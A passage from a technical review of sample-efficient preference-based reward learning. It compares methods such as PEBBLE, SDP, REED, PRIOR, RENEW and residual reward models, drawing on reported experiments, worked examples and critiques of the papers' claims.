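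The pretrained method outperformed PEBBLE at moving a point or a two-jointed arm to an unknown goal. Unlike PEBBLE, it also learned to close a window with 64 queries. On the robot-arm tasks, the expert skipped fewer queries and agreed with the true reward more often when using the pretrained method. Its reward model had already led the arm to the object, so the expert could compare a closed window with an open one, whereas PEBBLE's queries often showed two nearly identical arm positions. Some of the reduction in queries may therefore come from giving the expert better behaviour to compare, not only from a better estimate of the reward.

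Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, gave 48 answers per agent on the two-jointed arm. Pretraining improved the results for all three. Performance began to fall when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on a physical robot arm, using scripted labels and policies trained in simulation. The arm ended on average 5.6 and 6.1 centimetres from two new goals, compared with 12.9 and 10.5 for PEBBLE. Both of their method's averages missed their definition of success, which was ending within 2.5 centimetres of the goal.

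### When the new task is unlike the old ones

Hejna and Sadigh expect that training from scratch would work better on a task far outside the family of earlier tasks. Their closest evidence is a door-closing task with human feedback, where PEBBLE made real progress without any earlier data. The simplest way to close the door is to slam the arm into it. The pretrained reward model favoured grasping the handle first, as other tasks require, which probably hindered the agent.

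Fine-tuning on a few labels can also damage what a reward model learned in pretraining. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) trained robots to do a task and then used 20 to 400 scripted labels to teach them a style, such as closing a drawer from the right. When they fine-tuned the whole reward model, it gave high reward only to the narrow range of behaviour in the new labels, and agents often failed at the original task. The reward model had been pretrained on one task without meta-learning, so the experiment does not show that MAML has the same problem.

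They fixed it by leaving the original weights $\psi_0$ unchanged and training only a small correction:

$$\psi_0 + \psi_B\,\psi_A.$$

At the size used in the paper, the long, thin matrices $\psi_B$ and $\psi_A$ contain 8,192 numbers for a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, compared with 65,536 in the full layer. With 200 labels on a button-pressing task, the agent earned 1,044 on the original reward with this small correction and 210 with full fine-tuning. On the drawer task, however, the agent followed the new style better with full fine-tuning. In another test, a real four-legged robot had to stay on one side of the person it followed. It completed its original task in 65% of trials with the small correction and 10% with full fine-tuning.

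How closely the new task resembled the earlier ones mattered less in a study of language models. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, treated each language as a task and adapted a model to French with 100 preference labels. It made no clear difference whether the earlier labels were in four Romance languages or in four unrelated ones, such as Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi. But a helpful answer probably has much the same qualities in all of these languages, while a robot's reward for closing a door may conflict with its reward for opening one.

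### Meta-learning or simply more data

Hejna and Sadigh did not compare MAML with ordinary pretraining on the same tasks, so their results don't show how much the practice step contributes. Lin and colleagues made this comparison by removing the step. They measured how often a reward model trained on the full dataset preferred the adapted model's answers to the unadapted model's. With a 270-million-parameter model and 4,000 labels in the new language, most of the benefit came from the extra data. Ordinary pretraining on other languages raised the preference rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, and the practice step added another 1 to 2.5.

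With only 100 labels, the practice step helped more, especially for languages outside the families used in pretraining. With a seven-billion-parameter model and 40,000 labels, ordinary pretraining did better than MAML in all three languages tested. This fits the purpose of MAML, which prepares a model for a short adaptation and helps less when labels are plentiful.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each person as a task. Its reward model is a weighted combination of two shared reward functions, and a new user's few labels adjust only the weights. On a dataset of conversations with chatbots, it correctly predicted 64.9% of new users' choices, compared with 63.1% when it learned each user's weights without MAML. A single reward model shared by all users reached 64.2%, so personal models did better than the shared one only with meta-learning.

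### Copying old labels to a new task

In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that few-shot learning needs thousands of labels per earlier task and then hundreds or thousands more for the new one. Their method needs no human labels for the new task. It represents each segment as a short list of numbers intended to have the same meaning in every task, and each comparison as the difference between two such lists. It then matches unlabelled pairs from the new task to labelled pairs from earlier ones, copies the labels, and gives less weight to doubtful matches. *PEARL* (2023) had already transferred labels between robot tasks, but it matched the raw movements, which makes the result sensitive to differences between the tasks.

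Wang and colleagues report that their method performs as well as or better than methods trained on human labels for the new task. It relies on people wanting similar things across tasks, such as efficient movement and a stable grip. Because it collects no human labels for the new task, it would miss any change in what someone wants.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses labels from earlier tasks to train a program that recognises which preference a demonstration follows. In simulation, the program correctly labelled 96.4% of demonstrations of new tasks. However, it needs a fixed list of possible preferences and demonstrations that already contain the behaviour people want.

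### Giving bad data the lowest possible reward

Muslimani and Taylor's method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training or SDP, needs neither earlier labels nor successful recordings. In the main experiments, it started from 50,000 steps of random movement. The program labels every step with the lowest reward the environment can give, $r_{\min}$, which is usually zero. It then trains the reward model to predict this label by minimising the squared error:

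$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_{\min}-\hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)^2.$$

The program also adds these steps to the agent's memory and lets the agent train for a while before the first query. This changes how the agent moves, so people aren't asked to judge more random movement. The usual preference loop follows.

Some of the labels are false, because even random movement occasionally does something useful. But Muslimani and Taylor found that random movement by simulated walking and running robots earned true rewards close to zero, so the error was small. Without pretraining, a new network would give these movements arbitrary rewards, and only people's answers could correct them.

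Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. In a recording of random movement, it mostly waves in the air but touches the handle once. A person compares two segments of two steps each and prefers the one with a touch and a wave to the one with two waves.

| Step | True reward | Label | Predicted reward after pretraining | Predicted reward after one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving in the air | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
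| Touching the handle | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Before the person answers, both segments have a total reward of zero, so the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 50%. One gradient step of size 1 on the Bradley–Terry loss raises the reward for touching by 0.5 and lowers the reward for waving by 0.5, which raises the probability to 73%. The false label was easy to correct because it had made the rewards for touching and waving equal rather than putting them in the wrong order.

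The rewards in the old recording also have to be corrected, because the agent still learns from them. SDP relabels stored experience as PEBBLE does, so the stored touch in the example now earns 0.5. Performance fell when Muslimani and Taylor left the stored rewards at zero. The reward model may continue to undervalue touching the handle if no query shows people a segment in which the arm does so.

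The recordings mattered even though the pretrained reward model predicts zero everywhere. Pretraining on random numbers instead of real movements, or setting all the network's weights to zero, gave worse results. Pretraining on recordings of a fully trained agent made the method fail, because the labels then marked good behaviour as bad. The method therefore requires someone to know that the data are poor, even if nobody labels them.

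### Where SDP helped and where it made no difference

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE and three methods built on it, and tested each on nine simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. The table shows the final results for PEBBLE, averaged over five runs. The first four rows are scores and the others are success rates.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226 | 534 |
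| Two-legged walking | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Running | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Hammer a nail | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |
| Unlock a door | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Lock a door | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Open a window | 200 | 34% | 54% |

Across all four methods, SDP significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of 36 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 13. It helped all four methods with the pole, two-legged walking and hammering, but only one of them with running, locking a door and opening a window. The average fell in a few cases. For one method, success at locking a door fell from 62% to 40%, though with five runs this could be chance. There also appears to be an error in the significance tests for unlocking a door, where the paper lists a rise from 26% to 36% as significant and a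 rise from 20% to 80% as not significant.

SDP also worked with recordings of the same robot doing a different task. Data from a robot partly trained to stand helped with learning to walk about as much as data from random movement did, even though standing is part of walking and SDP had labeled the standing data as worthless.

Sixteen people, 12 of them with a background in AI or machine learning, answered preference queries in a study of SDP. They gave 40 answers per agent on the pendulum swing-up task and 48 on the cart-pole task. On both tasks, SDP significantly beat PEBBLE in either final performance or speed of learning. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors.

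The prior data took little effort to collect in these experiments. The 50,000 unlabelled steps amount to about 33 minutes of movement at the speed of the clips in the human study. With numerical ratings instead of comparisons, 15,000 steps worked about as well as 50,000 on two-legged walking, but 5,000 were too few. On a physical robot, half an hour of random movement could be slow to supervise or cause damage, but an engineer could use recordings of earlier failures instead.

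Pretraining on poor-quality data requires fewer labels than pretraining on earlier tasks, but it provides less information about the new task. With 1,000 labels for opening a drawer, PEBBLE with SDP succeeded 36% of the time, while a policy trained with the meta-learned reward model did as well as one trained on the true reward. The meta-learned model had already been trained on 1.5 million labelled comparisons from related tasks, which SDP did not use, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

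## Simulators and knowledge of how the environment behaves

Unlike labels from earlier tasks, knowledge of an environment's dynamics (what follows from each action) contains no information about what people want. An engineer may supply this knowledge as a physics simulator, or the agent can learn it from its own movements, because every step shows what an action led to. A model of the dynamics can predict that pulling the handle will open the drawer, but not whether anyone wants it open. If one person wants the drawer open and another wants it shut, the dynamics are the same for both, so only their answers to preference queries can distinguish the two rewards.

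Knowledge of the environment's dynamics can help a reward model learn more from each human answer. A simulator can produce behaviour for people to compare, and a learned dynamics model can show which combinations of state and action lead to the same outcome. If 1,000 combinations lead to only 50 outcomes, and people care only about outcomes, the reward model has 50 values to learn instead of 1,000. The dynamics may also help identify which moments in a segment mattered.

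### REED: learning which actions have similar outcomes

The usual reward model scores each state-action pair separately, and its training doesn't relate the pair to what happens next. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia et al., 2024) adds a prediction task that needs no labels. The method is called REED, for Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics.

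One network turns the state into a short list of numbers, another does the same for the action, and a third combines the two lists into a single one, $z_t^{sa}$. Two simple layers then use this combined list. Leaving out constants, they compute

$$\hat z_{t+1}^{s} = G\,z_t^{sa}, \qquad \hat r(s_t,a_t) = \tanh\big(w\cdot z_t^{sa}\big).$$

The first predicts the encoding of the next state, and the second gives the reward. Because the predictor $G$ is simple, most of the information about the dynamics has to be in $z_t^{sa}$. Actions with similar outcomes therefore tend to get similar encodings, and a label that changes the reward of one also changes that of the others.

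Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses for the prediction task. The distillation loss rewards similarity between the predicted and actual encodings of the next state. It has a degenerate solution, because a network that encodes every state identically makes perfect predictions. The contrastive loss avoids this by requiring the network to pick the true next state from a batch of candidates.

REED alternates between learning to predict and learning from preferences within PEBBLE's loop. Every 5,000 steps on robot-arm tasks, and every 20,000 or 30,000 on locomotion tasks, it trains the encoders on all the experience collected so far and copies them into the reward model. PEBBLE then runs its usual round of queries and training. With 50 labels on pairs of 50-step segments, people judge at most 5,000 steps, while the encoders can learn from the 500,000 or more that the agent takes.

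### What REED saved

The table shows results with an error-free scripted teacher, averaged over ten runs. Each figure is the agent's performance as a percentage of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved, averaged over all of training. It therefore reflects learning speed as well as final performance, and can exceed 100%.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
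|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 21% | 66% | 62% |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 74% | 86% | 90% |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 38% | 65% | 83% |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 56% | 110% | 110% |
| Running | 50 | 35% | 63% | 70% |
| Running | 500 | 86% | 88% | 94% |
| Press a button | 2,500 | 37% | collapsed | 49% |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 66% | collapsed | 65% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 2,500 | 15% | collapsed | 21% |
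| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 28% | collapsed | 47% |

The paper's main table lists the 83% under a competing method, probably by mistake. The complete results and the abstract of the first version, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), give it as REED's result.

Metcalf and colleagues write that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500 on all three locomotion tasks. By these averages, the claim holds against PEBBLE only for four-legged walking. On two-legged walking, REED needed 100 labels to beat PEBBLE with 500. On running, 50 labels with REED gave about the same result as 200 without it.

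On locomotion, REED's gains do seem to come from learning the dynamics. Its reward network differs slightly from PEBBLE's because it encodes states and actions separately, but without the prediction task this network did about as well as PEBBLE on both walking tasks. Another test used camera images and replaced the prediction task with one that matched each image to a distorted copy of itself. With 50 labels on two-legged walking, the agent reached 6% of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, with or without this matching task. The two versions of REED reached 18% and 28%.

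The robot-arm results are harder to attribute to dynamics. With 2,500 labels, the changed network alone reached 58% on button-pressing and 33% on sweeping, better than REED on both. Successive observations in these tasks are very similar, so the network learns little from predicting the next one, and the distillation version collapsed to the degenerate solution.

Metcalf and colleagues also report that REED helps most when labels are few or contain errors. The table fits the claim about few labels, but the claim about errors does not hold for every kind of error. With 50 labels, 10% of them wrong, contrastive REED raised performance on four-legged walking only from 40% to 49%, compared with 38% to 83% when all the labels were correct. On two-legged walking, wrong labels roughly halved the gain.

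REED's reward models were also easier to reuse than those from the Atari experiments. New agents trained on a frozen REED reward performed almost as well as the original agents on two-legged walking. On four-legged walking, with more than 200 labels, they did better than the original agents and learned faster than agents trained on the true reward.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

REED uses dynamics only to shape the reward model, so the agent still has to act out everything that people compare. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, move both the queries and the planning into a learned model. The agent first explores, and a network $\hat f$ learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. To plan, the program samples many action sequences, chains the predictions together and adds up the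 learned reward:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t,a_t), \qquad \tilde R = \sum_t \hat r(\hat s_t,a_t).$$

It also gives a bonus for unfamiliar states. It keeps the best action sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, then plans again from the state it reaches.

The program makes preference queries from the sequences sampled along the way, choosing the pairs with the highest information gain, so the queries require no extra robot movement. Early rounds contain varied and often poor behaviour, while the last round contains what the reward model currently rates highest. If the reward model is wrong, people therefore see the behaviour it favours before the robot carries it out.

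The environment model can also help produce more training data from a few demonstrations. The program trains a policy to imitate them, runs it inside the environment model with different amounts of random noise, and ranks the results on the assumption that less noise means better behaviour. This produces a ranking for pretraining the reward model without moving the robot.

### Fewer attempts, but the same number of labels

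Liu and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE on a maze in which the agent knows its coordinates, the same maze seen through images, and a simulated assistive robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. An error-free scripted teacher answered the queries and skipped those with nearly equal rewards. The table shows the results without demonstrations.

| Test | Labels | Method | Attempts before the first query | Attempts during reward learning | Result |
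|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | Learned model | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, images | 1,000 | Learned model | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Itch-scratching | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | reward of −46.1 |
| Itch-scratching | 80 | Learned model | 2,500 | 8 | reward of −26.9 |

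Both methods received the same number of labels on each task, so the experiments do not test whether one needs fewer labels. The method with the learned dynamics model needed far fewer attempts during reward learning, but training that model also took attempts. For a single user, this made its total higher than PEBBLE's on two of the three tasks. In the coordinate maze, it took 1,030 attempts in total, compared with 350 for PEBBLE.

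The learned model can need fewer attempts in total if many people teach the same robot, because the dynamics stay the same when the preferences differ. If both methods reuse their initial exploration, $n$ users need $1{,}000+30n$ attempts with the learned model and $150+200n$ with PEBBLE. The totals are equal at five users, and the learned model needs fewer attempts with six or more.

Adding two demonstrations let the agent solve the coordinate maze after 18 attempts, whereas without them it had no success by that point. Ten demonstrations raised success in the image maze from 25% to 69%. Liu and colleagues also trained a one-legged robot to do a backflip, using 5,000 exploratory attempts to learn the dynamics, but they show only an example and don't compare the result with another method.

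*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives more direct evidence that asking about simulated behaviour can reduce the number of labels needed. Its method learns a dynamics model from a fixed set of recordings and asks for preferences about behaviour simulated in that model. It achieved better results with far fewer queries than asking about the recordings themselves, the approach used in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) to learn without a simulator. One test simulated sepsis treatment, where trying out actions on real patients would be unacceptable.

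More recent work gives the program more control over what it simulates. *UBP2* (2026) accounts for uncertainty when planning in a learned model, and on average it needed less experience on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks than earlier methods with or without such a model. *CRED* (2026) changes the simulated environment itself to make queries more informative. If the table in the earlier cup-and-vase example were empty, no pair of trajectories could reveal how far the arm should stay from a vase, but a program that can alter the scene could add one.

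### PRIOR: guessing which moments mattered

Gao and colleagues used a demonstration to decide which steps of a segment deserve the credit for its label. Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, use dynamics instead. Their framework, PRIOR, trains a transformer to predict the last state of a segment from the earlier ones. A transformer gives each input an attention weight, which determines how much that input contributes to the prediction. PRIOR assumes that states with high weights also mattered to the person, and an extra loss pushes the rewards towards the same pattern:

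$$L_r = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\hat r)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ contains the attention weights, the softmax turns the segment's rewards into shares that sum to one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A second loss uses a similar guess from a network that learns to predict the preference labels, so it relies on people's answers rather than on dynamics. Both losses are soft constraints that the program adds to the usual cross-entropy loss with fixed weights, so strong evidence from the labels can outweigh them.

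The claim that PRIOR halves the feedback needed comes from an 8×8 grid, where the agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. With a scripted teacher, PRIOR needed 40 queries and PEBBLE needed 96. PRIOR also used hand-chosen descriptions such as "at the top edge", which are another kind of prior knowledge.

The learned reward counted as a success only if it was negative everywhere and lower further from the goal. Neither the comparisons nor PRIOR's extra losses can determine the overall level of a reward, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the softmax unchanged. So it is unclear why PRIOR found negative rewards and PEBBLE did not. The level matters in this task because an agent that earns a positive reward at every step can gain more by wandering than by finishing. When Verma and Metcalf forced the rewards to be negative in both methods, both agents learned the best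 route, though PRIOR's reward was still closer to the true one. That constraint alone might have given PEBBLE much of the saving.

The first version has another weakness, which is that the dynamics loss gives high rewards to states with high attention. A decisive moment can also be a disaster, such as a fall. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, address this by using attention only to divide up the reward that the model already predicts for the segment. The target for step $t$ is

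$$r_t^{\text{target}} = \alpha_t \sum_{k}\hat r(s_k,a_k),$$

and the extra loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted rewards and these targets. If a segment has three steps with predicted rewards of 1 each and attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the targets are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The total remains 3, so the targets favour neither segment in a comparison. A fall in a segment with a positive total would still get a positive target, however.

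This loss also shows that dynamics alone cannot determine which outcome is preferred. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses every target and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss cannot distinguish a reward for opening the drawer from one for keeping it shut. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it perfectly. When Verma and Metcalf weighted the loss so heavily that the preference labels had no influence, the agent learned nothing.

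With labels, the method did better than PEBBLE and three of its successors. Averaged over six robot-arm tasks, it reached 66% of the success rate achieved with the true reward, compared with 56% for PEBBLE. On three locomotion tasks, it reached 59% of the true-reward performance, compared with 48% for PEBBLE. The method did only about as well as PEBBLE when it divided the predicted reward evenly between steps instead of using attention weights, so the weights seem to matter. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with all of them correct.

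Verma and Metcalf report at least 80% success on robot-arm tasks with as little as half the feedback. They gave every method the same number of labels on a fixed schedule and inferred the reduction from how early in training each one succeeded. Labels and environment steps therefore rose together, and distinguishing a reduction in labels from a reduction in steps would require separate runs with fewer total labels. The experiments also used scripted teachers, so they did not test whether the attention weights match what people notice.

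### When people judge behaviour that could not happen

When people are asked to compare imagined behaviours, they may prefer one that is impossible in the real environment. REED and PRIOR avoid this problem because the segments they show people come from real experience. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which a faulty model lets the agent pass through a wall. One imagined path goes through the wall and reaches the goal in three steps, while the other goes around it in seven. A person asked which is better may well choose the shorter path.

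That answer accurately reflects what the person wants. If the reward depends only on the agent's position, the answer may do little harm, because reaching the goal quickly is still good. If the reward also depends on the action, the reward model may learn to assign high reward to driving into the wall. Either way, the answer doesn't correct the dynamics model, so the agent will keep planning to use the shortcut. Replanning after every step, as Liu and colleagues do, starts each new plan from the robot's real position, but the dynamics model may produce the same impossible route again.

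Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead ask which behaviour is more realistic and use the answers to train the dynamics model. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace a segment's total reward with the logarithm of its probability under the model. For a single step, this gives

$$P(\text{first is more realistic}) = \frac{\hat T_1}{\hat T_1+\hat T_2},$$

where $\hat T_1$ and $\hat T_2$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two transitions. If it gives 0.2 to stopping at the wall and 0.8 to passing through, it predicts a 20% chance that a person will find stopping more realistic. When the person does choose stopping, training raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through.

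Most of RENEW's queries are about situations where several copies of the dynamics model make different predictions. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 scripted labels.

| Maze size | Before | Questions from random states | Questions from uncertain states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
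| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

These labels add to the ones needed to learn the reward, and may outnumber them. Liu and colleagues used only 60 preference labels to teach an agent their coordinate maze, though that was a different kind of maze. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to learn dynamics. A model trained from scratch needed around a million of them to reach an error similar to that of a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. If the robot can safely try the doubtful action, a few real attempts will probably take less effort than asking people about it. The experiments did not test whether the repaired models led to better policies.

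People can easily see that a robot has passed through a wall, but may not notice that a simulated floor has slightly too little friction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues address only obvious violations. A common safeguard against less visible errors is pessimism, which lowers the value of plans that pass through states where the dynamics model is uncertain. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes pessimism as crucial when simulating behaviour. However, a pessimistic agent may avoid good behaviour only because the recordings contain too little of it.

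More preference labels do not remove the error caused by a wrong dynamics model. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) prove bounds for an agent that cannot observe the full state and has to infer it with a learned model. People label real behaviour, but the learner may be wrong about which states they were judging. Part of the bound on the reward error shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another part depends on the accuracy of the dynamics model and does not shrink.

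Their analysis also shows how such errors build up over time. If the model's inaccuracy adds an error of at most $c$ at each step, the expected error in the inferred state after $t$ steps is at most

$$c\,\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how slowly old errors fade, which depends on the environment and how the agent observes it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the error never exceeds $2c$, while with $\alpha = 0.9$ it can reach $10c$. The guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 1.

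## A hand-written or generated reward plus a learned correction: Residual Reward Models

Knowledge of the dynamics cannot tell a learner what people want, but engineers usually have a rough idea of that too. Someone who wants a robot arm to press a button can easily write a reward for moving towards it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep such a rough reward fixed and use preferences only to learn what to add to it. The total reward is

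$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big).$$

Here $r^0$ is the prior reward, which stays fixed during training, and $r'$ is the residual, a neural network that learns from preference labels. The residual takes the state, the action and the prior's value as inputs. This makes it easy to learn corrections that depend on the prior, such as lowering the reward wherever the prior is high.

The paper gives the example of a car that has to drive around obstacles to reach a goal. It is easy to write a penalty for hitting an obstacle and a bonus for arriving, but harder to write a formula for a safe speed near each obstacle or for the route that loses the least speed, so the learned correction has to supply these.

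### A Gaussian belief centred on the prior reward

Cao and colleagues derive the sum from Bayes' rule. Suppose the designer believes that the right reward is close to $r^0$, with errors that follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The term $-\log p(r)$ is then, up to a constant, the squared distance from the prior reward divided by $2\sigma^2$. This distance is the residual itself, so the most probable reward is the one that minimises

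$$\mathrm{loss}(r^0+r') + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{s,a} r'(s,a)^2.$$

This prior contains knowledge of the task, unlike the zero-centred prior of the 2017 method, and $\sigma$ determines how many answers it takes to override that knowledge.

Suppose a robot arm has to press a button, and the prior reward is higher when the gripper is closer to it. In one state, the gripper is beside the button but can't press it from there, and the prior reward is 0.5. In another, the gripper is further away but lined up to press, and the prior reward is −0.5. For single-step segments, the prior alone predicts only a 27% chance that a person will prefer the second state.

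If the person does prefer it and $\sigma$ is 1, the formula lowers the first reward by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5. Both rewards are then zero, so one answer turns the wrong ranking into a tie, and a second matching answer reverses the ranking. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, reaching a tie takes four such answers.

### A hard limit in place of the penalty

In their experiments, Cao and colleagues replace the squared penalty with a tanh function at the end of the network, which keeps the residual between −1 and 1. Nothing penalizes a large residual within those limits, so a few answers can change it a lot. In the example, it can raise the second state's reward to almost 0.5 and lower the first's to almost −0.5, which swaps them. Those rewards predict the person's choice with a probability of only 73%, but the segments in the experiments are 50 steps long. If one segment's reward is higher by just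 0.1 per step, the total difference is 5 and the probability is above 99%.

The limit also makes some errors impossible to correct. If the prior gave the two states 1.5 and −1.5, the largest possible correction would still leave the first about 1 ahead of the second. The limit rules out the larger correction needed to reverse their order, which a Gaussian belief would only make improbable. In the paper's car example, the hand-written bonus for arriving is 10. With a residual this small, people could never teach the car that a step inside the goal area is worth less than a step outside it, however recklessly the car got there.

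The scale of the prior therefore matters. If its values lie between −1 and 1, they differ by at most 2, and the residual can reverse almost any ranking. Cao and colleagues say they normalised their hand-written priors for this kind of use. Scaling matters even more for a reward learned from demonstrations, which may have no natural scale.

### The priors

The hand-written priors are negative distances, so the reward rises as the distance shrinks. A reaching prior uses the distance from the gripper to the object, and a moving prior uses the distance from the object to its target. The full prior adds the two.

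Cao and colleagues learn the imitation prior from 50 demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and keep the reward once training has converged. This training requires separate experience in the environment before the first preference query.

The rest of the method follows PEBBLE but skips its initial exploration phase, because the prior already guides the agent from the start. The results below come from the version of the paper that tests five simulated robot-arm tasks with five runs each. A later version extends the main comparison to eight tasks with ten runs each and adds a prior that GPT-5 wrote as code.

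### Why fine-tuning the same reward stalled

On the Button-press task, Cao and colleagues compared two ways to use the same kind of imitation reward. When they froze the reward and added a residual, the agent's success rate reached 100%. When they took the more obvious approach and kept training the same network on preference labels, the agent succeeded only about 20% of the time after a million steps.

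They blame the change of loss function between the two stages. If a network's prediction is wrong by 10, the squared-error loss has a gradient of 20 with respect to that prediction, while the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to a segment's total predicted reward never exceeds 1. The two losses can also pull the weights in different directions. Switching from one to the other can therefore disrupt what the network has learned. A residual network avoids this because it trains on one loss from the start.

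This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The paper describes the first stage as using squared error, whereas adversarial inverse reinforcement learning normally trains a classifier with a cross-entropy loss. Forgetting would explain the result equally well, since training on preference labels cannot change a frozen prior. The comparison also covers only one task.

Other evidence suggests that the problem occurs in some cases but not all. Pretraining a reward on a demonstration also hurt performance in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* criticizes two-stage training but describes it as working well in practice. Pretraining also worked for Hejna and Sadigh, but they used the preference loss in both stages.

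Changing the objective after pretraining need not be harmful in imitation learning either. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) first trains a policy to copy demonstrations, uses the logarithm of its action probabilities as a starting reward, and then trains that reward on a different, adversarial objective. For environments with a limited number of states and actions, the paper proves a guarantee that, given enough demonstrations, is better than an existing one for a method without pretraining.

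### Faster learning from the same labels

In the main experiments, every preference method received 50 scripted labels every 5,000 steps, or 10,000 labels over a million steps. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 8 to 14 hours to give that many. The table shows success rates averaged over all of training, so a method scores higher if it learns sooner. Each figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of results.

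| Method | Button-press | Sweep-into | Window-open | Door-unlock | Door-open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 71% | 28% | 84% | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| Moving prior | 76% | 32% | 90% | 74% | 78% | 70% |
| Reaching prior | 87% | 49% | 88% | 79% | 80% | 76% |
| Full prior | 88% | 49% | 88% | 76% | 83% | 78% |
| Imitation prior | 74% | 41% | 86% | 79% | 75% | 71% |
| True reward | 91% | 80% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 89% |

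The full prior closes a little more than half of the average gap between PEBBLE and an agent trained on the true reward. Every method uses the same label schedule, so this shows faster learning rather than a reduction in labels. The differences on Window-open and Door-unlock are small compared with the confidence intervals, which extend about six to eight points either way.

The reaching prior does nearly as well as the full one. Cao and colleagues conclude that a good prior should reward the first step of a task. Until the arm touches the object, the object stays still and the moving prior gives the same reward whatever the arm does, while the reaching prior gives useful guidance from the first movement. The rule fits these tasks, in which the arm reaches an object and then moves it, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results.

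Cao and colleagues also trained agents on the priors alone. On Door-unlock, these agents succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the residual raised this to 100%. On the other four tasks, some priors, including the full one, were enough for an agent to learn quickly without labels. This is less surprising given the benchmark's true rewards. The one for pressing a button, for example, combines closeness to the button with how far the arm has pushed it, and the full prior measures nearly the same things. On such tasks, the experiment compares PEBBLE with a method that has most of the true reward before its first query.

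The method does not depend on PEBBLE. Adding a prior also improved two of PEBBLE's successors: SURF, which uses unlabelled segments and data augmentation, and Meta-Reward-Net, which uses the policy's value estimates when learning the reward. One Meta-Reward-Net test used only 100 labels. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains only on data collected by the current policy, the prior raised the success rate at sweeping an object into a hole from about 10% to 20% after three million steps.

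### Priors for a robot that sees only images

The distance priors require the object's position, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. For agents that learn from images, Cao and colleagues instead used the gripper's distance from the object's starting position, which is known in advance. Another prior penalised the arm for leaving a region around its expected path. An imitation prior used 100 demonstrations.

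| Method | Button-press | Sweep-into |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE with images | 60% | 2% |
| Penalty for leaving the region | 66% | 40% |
| Distance to the object's starting place | 75% | 45% |
| Imitation prior | 90% | 66% |
| True reward | 94% | 85% |

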